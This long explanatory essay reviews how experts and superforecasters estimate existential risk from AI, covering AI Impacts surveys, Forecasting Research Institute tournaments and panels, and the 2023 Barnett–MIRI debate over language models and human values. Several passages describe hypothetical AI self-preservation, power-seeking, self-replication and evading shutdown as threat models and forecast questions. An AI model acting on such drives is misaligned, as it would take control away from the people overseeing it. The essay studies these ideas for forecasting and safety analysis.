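The 2023 respondents expected to wait longest for AI to do a mathematics task. Given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, an AI would have to "solve one without more input from humans". The aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

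On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that the proof was correct.

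On a strict reading, this proof doesn't meet the survey's condition, because Claude had human help. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search. Alpöge's own account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The Clay Institute has a similar difficulty with its prize rules, which its president told the BBC came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute hasn't decided whether to pay.

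The forecast was still far too late. The list could include any long-standing problem, and AI had already solved hundreds of those and the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also on the Clay list. It would be strange if a system that needed no human guidance were still decades away. Other experts were also surprised. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and superforecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%.

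In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Yudkowsky said that, of all mathematical results, this was the one people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Claude helped prove it without seizing any resources, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI good enough to find such a proof would do anything to find it. But Bostrom's example was about a superintelligence able to rebuild the solar system, and nobody has tested an AI with that power.

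### Dates moved and risk estimates did not

AI Impacts kept the wording of its surveys almost unchanged, so they are the best available comparison of researchers' beliefs before and after ChatGPT. A dash means the published results include no figure or the question was new.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Aggregate 50% date for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
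| Median chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that human inability to control AI causes it | – | 10% | 10% |
| Median rating of the intelligence explosion argument | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

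Researchers surveyed in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but their median estimate of the danger was the same. Support for safety research rose by one percentage point between the two surveys. It had risen by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date of HLMI hardly changed.

Answers to the two extinction questions depended on the wording. The median probability was twice as high when the question specified that people failed to control AI as when it asked about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because any catastrophe caused by failing to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. In 2022 AI Impacts thought the gap might be due to chance, since different people answered each version and there were only about 150 in each group. It also suggested that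 a more specific story can make an event seem more probable. Chance is no longer a good explanation, because the same gap appeared in 2023, when 1,321 people answered one version and 661 the other. The medians did not change between the two surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that time.

The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the answers shifted lower overall. The share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5% because so many people chose that number. It would have reached 10% only if half the respondents had answered 10% or more, and dropped only if more than half had answered below 5%. In 2023, 42% answered below 5%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) describes an earlier shift in the opposite direction, in which the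 most notable difference between the 2016 and 2022 answers was a new group who thought an extremely bad outcome very likely.

On the two questions that named extinction directly, the mean answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other. These results don't support the conclusion that researchers became less afraid after ChatGPT.

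### Questions about the argument itself

Some questions covered steps in the argument for danger, not just its conclusion. One described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research, including research on AI, and so make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. About half thought it at least as likely as not: 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. The median answer was 41–60% each time. This was partly luck, because the 2016 median would have fallen to 21–40% if another two in a hundred respondents had chosen a lower option, but the full spread of answers was also similar each time. Rapid self-improvement was central to Yudkowsky's early case, and the arrival of language models seems not to have changed how believable researchers in general found it.

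Another question quoted an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that human values are very hard to pin down, so an AI's objective may not match them, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and gather resources to succeed at its task. He adds that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly. For example, a driverless taxi whose only objective is a short journey controls its speed, its route and how sharply it brakes, and nothing in the objective stops it from injuring the passengers.

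| Response to Russell's argument | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 18% | 14% |
| A moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 57% | 57% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 27% | 31% |

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Fewer respondents than in 2022 dismissed the problem, and fewer ranked it among the most important. More than half considered it at least very important in both years, but most didn't think it deserved priority over other work.

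No question in the surveys came closer to addressing the premises, but respondents still judged the whole argument at once, so someone could reject the claim about gathering resources and still call the problem important. Russell's argument, from 2014, is also about a system that maximises a fixed objective. AI Impacts didn't ask whether a model trained on human text works like that, or whether it might simply understand what people want, though people disagreed about both after ChatGPT.

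The 2023 survey added a question asking respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Over 80% thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and about as many thought it likely that they would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Grace and colleagues point out that this is arguably the most sinister of the eleven, because one well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on it.

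The typical researcher doubted that AI would seek power, a key premise, but that doubt is consistent with a 5% risk of disaster. Someone who sees a 30% chance of power-seeking AI, and a one in six chance that it would end in disaster, arrives at 5%. Nobody recorded whether respondents reasoned this way. Because the question was new, the answers can't show whether ChatGPT had changed how likely researchers thought power-seeking was.

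### Why the risk estimates stayed the same

Perhaps researchers think the danger depends on what advanced AI is like, not on when it arrives. When AI Impacts asked about the effects of HLMI, it told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and the two extinction questions it asked in both years had no deadline. Respondents could therefore move their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 and keep their risk estimate at 5% without contradicting themselves. However, an earlier date leaves less time to prepare, which should matter a little. ChatGPT also gave researchers evidence about what advanced AI might be like, so this explanation works only if they found that evidence irrelevant or evenly balanced.

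Many people may also have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the median the same. Some researchers might have worried less about misunderstood goals after seeing ChatGPT follow vague instructions sensibly, while others might have worried more after seeing companies rush to compete with it. Only comparing the same people's answers over time would show this. AI Impacts did contact earlier respondents again in 2022 for this purpose, but they made up only about 6% of that year's sample, so the figures above mostly compare different people.

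A less flattering explanation is that 5% is like the "five years" that respondents gave for so many tasks, a round number that sounds reasonable. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. In the FAQ, Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that most respondents didn't think the risk was negligible. But someone who considers the outcome unlikely, though worth taking seriously, may have no particular reason to write 5% instead of 3% or 8%, so a year of news could change their opinion somewhat without changing their answer.

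Many researchers may also not know the arguments well enough for new evidence to affect their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. AI Impacts found a smaller difference of the same kind in 2023, with a median estimate for extinction of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The causation may run in both directions, since people who are already worried may read more about the subject. But someone whose 5% estimate didn't depend on how AI gets its goals has no reason to change it after learning that AI now gets them from training on human text.

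The effect of wording favours these last two explanations, because people who had thought the risk through shouldn't double their estimate when a question names a cause. If so, the steady 5% doesn't support critics who say researchers ignored evidence against the danger, or defenders who say researchers carefully judged that language models made no difference to it.

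## Tournaments and panels that record reasons, 2022 to 2026

The AI Impacts surveys collected estimates of the danger but few reasons, so nobody can tell why the typical answer stayed at 5% after ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people predict major risks, has run several projects since 2022 that collect both. In two of them, it also asked people who disagreed to debate each other, to see whether their estimates would converge.

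### The persuasion tournament of 2022

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on at least one major threat, such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, participants worked through four stages and refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. FRI offered prizes for the quality of their reasons as well as the accuracy of their forecasts.

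Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the ordinary way, so FRI used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. FRI rewarded them for getting those predictions right.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
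| The same: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept. But few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

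Participants attributed some of this to the format. One said their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, who took so long to reply that the participant had forgotten the subject by then. Another had spent so much time on LessWrong that they had forgotten some smart people thought recent AI was mostly hype, and had no argument ready for them. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, while only 9% of the superforecasters had.

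The teams' written reasons dealt mainly with whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone. Doubters wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the great effort of hunting them down. They also thought that AI would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space. Worried participants suggested engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They thought an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that humans need. In Hadshar's summary, nobody discusses whether a system trained on human writing might understand what people want. Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing power and data, appear only in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive.

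A follow-up survey suggests that much of the gap was about timing. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median 0.225% for extinction by 2100 and the experts 2%, a ninefold difference. When FRI told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%. When FRI also moved the deadline to 2200, they rose to 3% and 7%, little more than a twofold difference. The comparison is rough because the follow-up asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause.

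Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That top fifth contained only five people, so the result is weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Skill at guessing opinions may not carry over to predicting events in 2100.

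### How the forecasts did

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* lists the probability that each group had given to the actual result on each of four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
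| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, but the superforecasters were further off. If we score them as Christiano and Yudkowsky scored their olympiad bet, the gold medal favours the experts by log₂(8.6/2.3) ≈ 1.9 bits. All four outcomes together favour them by about 6 bits, or 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes are treated as independent. Anyone who underrated language models in general would have been wrong about all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that, though it still favours them.

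The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts had predicted faster technical progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

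FRI then looked for a link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Giving participants more weight for being accurate on the 38 questions hardly changes the group's estimate of the danger, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views about it. This makes it hard to use good forecasts of language models as support for a view on risk. A worried reader might still argue that the experts' 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38% because the experts saw the progress coming more clearly, while a sceptical reader might prefer the superforecasters because of their long record in other tournaments.

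Short-range skill may still be relevant despite this result. With only 38 questions, luck could hide a real connection. Each person's score also combined questions about AI benchmarks with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so someone who was excellent on language models and poor on everything else would look average. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

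### Sceptics and worried researchers in 2023

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Scott Alexander thought even a smart person might not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. FRI's next project, in April and May 2023, covered only AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated on a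 private forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

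The debate accounted for little of even that small convergence. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians and the public were beginning to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave that response as the reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI development now seemed more likely. This is one of the few dated records of why a language model's release changed someone's estimate of the risk. The reason was political, and none of the three said they had learned anything from GPT-4 about what goals an AI would have.

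Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that humanity can avoid extinction only if many things go right.

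### What a crux is worth

The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, which here are questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and that would change people's estimates for 2100. Together they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these by "value of information", which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their belief. A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and would change that belief.

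Their example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two numbers have to average 20%:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

If they averaged more, Alice would already have reason to raise her estimate today.

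Each possible change then gets a score, which depends on the old estimate p and the new estimate q:

q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The rise to 28% scores 0.00797 and the fall to 15.7% scores 0.00267. The crux is worth 0.0045, the average of the two scores, again weighted by their chances. By the same formula, learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so her crux is about 2% as valuable as that certainty. This was roughly typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

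A crux can be informative for each of two people and still leave them as far apart as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question could be expected to narrow a disagreement. In the ideal case, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about growth, so by 2030 they should agree about the risk.

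The real participants had no question like that. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant could expect the answer to shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The groups' median answers help to explain why the expected change was so small.

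| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 0.1% | 22.8% |

The two groups would stay more than 20 points apart whatever METR finds. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group slightly, since something could still go wrong in the remaining 70 years. People with very low estimates also can't expect large changes without being inconsistent. If a sceptic at 0.1% saw more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, their average future estimate would be above 0.1%, so they should raise their present estimate.

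Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their own estimates. The sceptics' estimate wouldn't change in that case, but it would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. A solution to the alignment problem that worked in theory would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

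Progress in what AI can do made surprisingly poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if American economic growth sped up, or if AI wrote academic articles and popular apps by itself. If AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, the concerned group would put the risk at 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics would stay at roughly 0.1% either way. By the participants' own answers in 2023, news of AI solving such problems should hardly affect their dispute.

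Another project by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that popular forecasting questions share this weakness. The institute built questions from structured interviews with experts and had eight superforecasters estimate how much they would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause extinction. By their estimates, the average interview-based question was nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample was small, but the result points in the same direction as the 2023 results.

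### What divided the two groups

The sceptics and the concerned group both expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

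They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the gap. The medians were still 1% and 32% for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

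The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as misaligned AI halving the population or AI making people's lives miserable. The sceptics gave these outcomes a combined probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because the question changed both the deadline and the outcomes, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. But "sceptic" is a misleading name for someone who sees a 30% chance of AI eventually doing terrible harm, and several sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk of extinction high.

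Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the dispute to beliefs that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously.

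Differences in confidence about each step compound over a long argument. If extinction requires five things to happen and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the total probability is 59%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. The concerned group's neglected point is that the same arithmetic can apply to survival. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the probability of survival is only 59%. Multiplying probabilities therefore can't settle the matter until people agree on whether survival or extinction is the outcome that needs explaining.

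Readers of FRI's summary debated whether trusting such arguments is a fault. One asked whether the concerned group reasons like this about everything, because doing it only for AI would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, while a doubter can point to the past. A third accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign.

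The third reader gives good reasons not to be confident in a long argument, but they are weaker support for an estimate of 0.12%. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and expecting slow change had led them to make poor forecasts about language models.

### Following the same people

In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing. Their explanations totalled 1.7 million words in the first three rounds.

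Murphy and colleagues also asked experts for ranges, which let them separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, as a list of medians alone could not. Each accounted for about half the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

Some of the forecasts are already out of date. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened about a year later.

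In April and May 2026, the eighth wave repeated a question from the first. Participants placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

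| | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Changes that cancel out were one possible explanation for the steady 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. The panel shows that such changes do occur, at least for forecasts of impact, though some of them may be noise from people who couldn't remember what they had answered nine months earlier.

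Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had been the more cautious group about AI, although the two projects had different experts.

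The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Someone with these views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Their chance would reach 50% in about 2057, judging by the experts' median of 2065 for the 75th percentile.

Silver's scale ranks how much a technology changes society, not how dangerous it is. A participant who expects AI to end poverty and one who expects it to cause human extinction could both choose level 10.

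### A forecast mistaken for a probability

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, the fastest of the three described. But FRI had actually asked participants what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match.

A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. FRI scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average share they expect:

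0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

By the same calculation, someone who shared that opinion of the panel and answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. Nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from their answers without knowing how much each of them trusted the panel. Some may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages with its scenarios. One superforecaster admitted answering as if FRI had asked for a probability.

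FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and FRI could still score a forecast of the panel's votes. One of the researchers, Ezra Karger, added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism had no large effect on them. Both points are fair, but titotal replied that only a handful of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole, and that many readers would quote this one. FRI could have asked for the probability directly and then added a question it could score.

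### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection needn't apply to all forecasting, and Narayanan co-wrote the first LEAP report, which mostly covers outcomes that can later be measured.

Extinction is harder to forecast. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation. Nor can anyone check a forecaster's record on questions about 2100. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of our uncertainty here comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability represents ignorance badly. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has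 seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A decision-maker learns more from both numbers than from a single number between them.

FRI's own survey of the public produced some of the most striking evidence for the objection. FRI asked some people for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. With a world population of eight billion, 5% means 400 million expected deaths and 1 in 15 million means about 530.

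The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. In the comments on FRI's announcement of the tournament results, one person blamed the odds format, because people usually associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing percentages alongside rare events and odds alongside common ones.

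An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most experts already had views about the risk and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. The forecasts offer some support for this. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving very small numbers.

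The commenter who had blamed the format agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that it could still be large. If a switch to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, their forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would become about 4 in a million and 3 in a million, and the disagreement that FRI spent two projects investigating would vanish. These figures are invented, but testing both formats on experts would show whether anything like this happens. The employee said that FRI had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities.

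Forecasters also reply that policy debates are harder without numbers, because people can't see where they disagree. The 2023 collaboration supports this. Without the estimates of 90% and 88%, few people would have guessed that the sceptics and the concerned group agreed so closely on the probability of powerful AI arriving by 2100.

Rough numbers may be enough for some decisions. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both said they would spend the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk on AI. One sceptic in the later study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". That is reasonable for anything between 1% and 25% but not for 1 in 15 million, so the argument holds only if informed people would still give something like 1% when asked for odds.

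## The 2023 dispute over language models and human values

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that the model should make people at MIRI more hopeful about AI. They disagreed, and the two sides were soon arguing about what MIRI had believed years earlier. An old survey or forecast with the right question could have settled much of that argument.

### Barnett's argument

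MIRI often illustrated the danger of AI with stories about wishes that go wrong. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a wish-granting machine throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

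Barnett's post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, connects these stories with what MIRI called the value identification problem. He took this to be the problem of writing an explicit function that rates any outcome about as reliably as an ordinary person would. In the example of the trapped mother, the function would have to account for her health as well as her distance from the building, and nobody knew how to list every such factor.

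Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what users meant even when their words allowed a less sensible reading. With a later model, engineers could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answer to train another AI. Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding human values, since an AI might understand them but lie about them or keep quiet. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so people could check and use them.

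Barnett divided making AI safe into two tasks: specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it. He believed that MIRI had described both as hard and that the first had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the second task was easy.

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He worried about the complexity of human values because all of it has to get into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions and much harder. He compared GPT-4's good answers to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use them but has never been built for reasons other than bad bearings.

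Soares denied that GPT-4 had completed even the first task. MIRI wanted a concept of value that would still be good after a far more intelligent AI had pursued it to extremes. GPT-4 can work out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares didn't think anyone could extract such a concept from answers to everyday dilemmas. He also considered this the smaller task, and roughly estimated that being able to aim an AI at any chosen target was at least 80% of the problem.

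Rob Bensinger concedes more, accepting that MIRI was wrong when it predicted that extra computing power without deep new insights was unlikely to be the key to advanced AI. He also grants that the GPT models surprised MIRI more than many other developments would have. But he thinks early progress in language would be a reason for optimism only if someone saw how to use it on the central problem.

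Barnett objected that his critics were answering a claim he had not made. He wrote more than once in his post that MIRI never expected AI to fail to understand human values. His claim was about an explicit, usable statement of those values outside the AI. When another reader summarised the dispute in roughly those terms, Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

A defender of MIRI answered this version by saying that programmers could also make an AI phone a random person and ask what is good, yet nobody thinks telephones solve part of the alignment problem. Another reader replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and can't take in its plans, whereas engineers could build a language model into the AI. That is an advantage, but engineers would still have to find a way to make the AI act on the answers.

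How much GPT-4 should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely they think the second task, making an AI pursue human values, is to succeed. If GPT-4 raises the chance of specifying those values well enough from 50% to 90%, someone who gives the second task a 5% chance should raise their estimate of complete success from 2.5% to 4.5%, while someone who gives it an 80% chance should go from 40% to 72%. A MIRI researcher could therefore accept Barnett's point in full and hardly change their total, so an unchanged total is not evidence of stubbornness. But they could still have said plainly that the first task had turned out easier. MIRI's replies mostly denied either that GPT-4 had done the first task or that this task had been very important.

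### Two readings of the same texts

Both sides found support in MIRI's old writing, sometimes in the same paper. Barnett quoted a passage from *The Value Learning Problem* in which Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Soares and Bensinger quoted the paper's abstract, where Soares warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. The two passages are compatible. Together they suggest that MIRI worried both about extracting human preferences and about getting a machine to act on them, but they don't show how much it worried about each.

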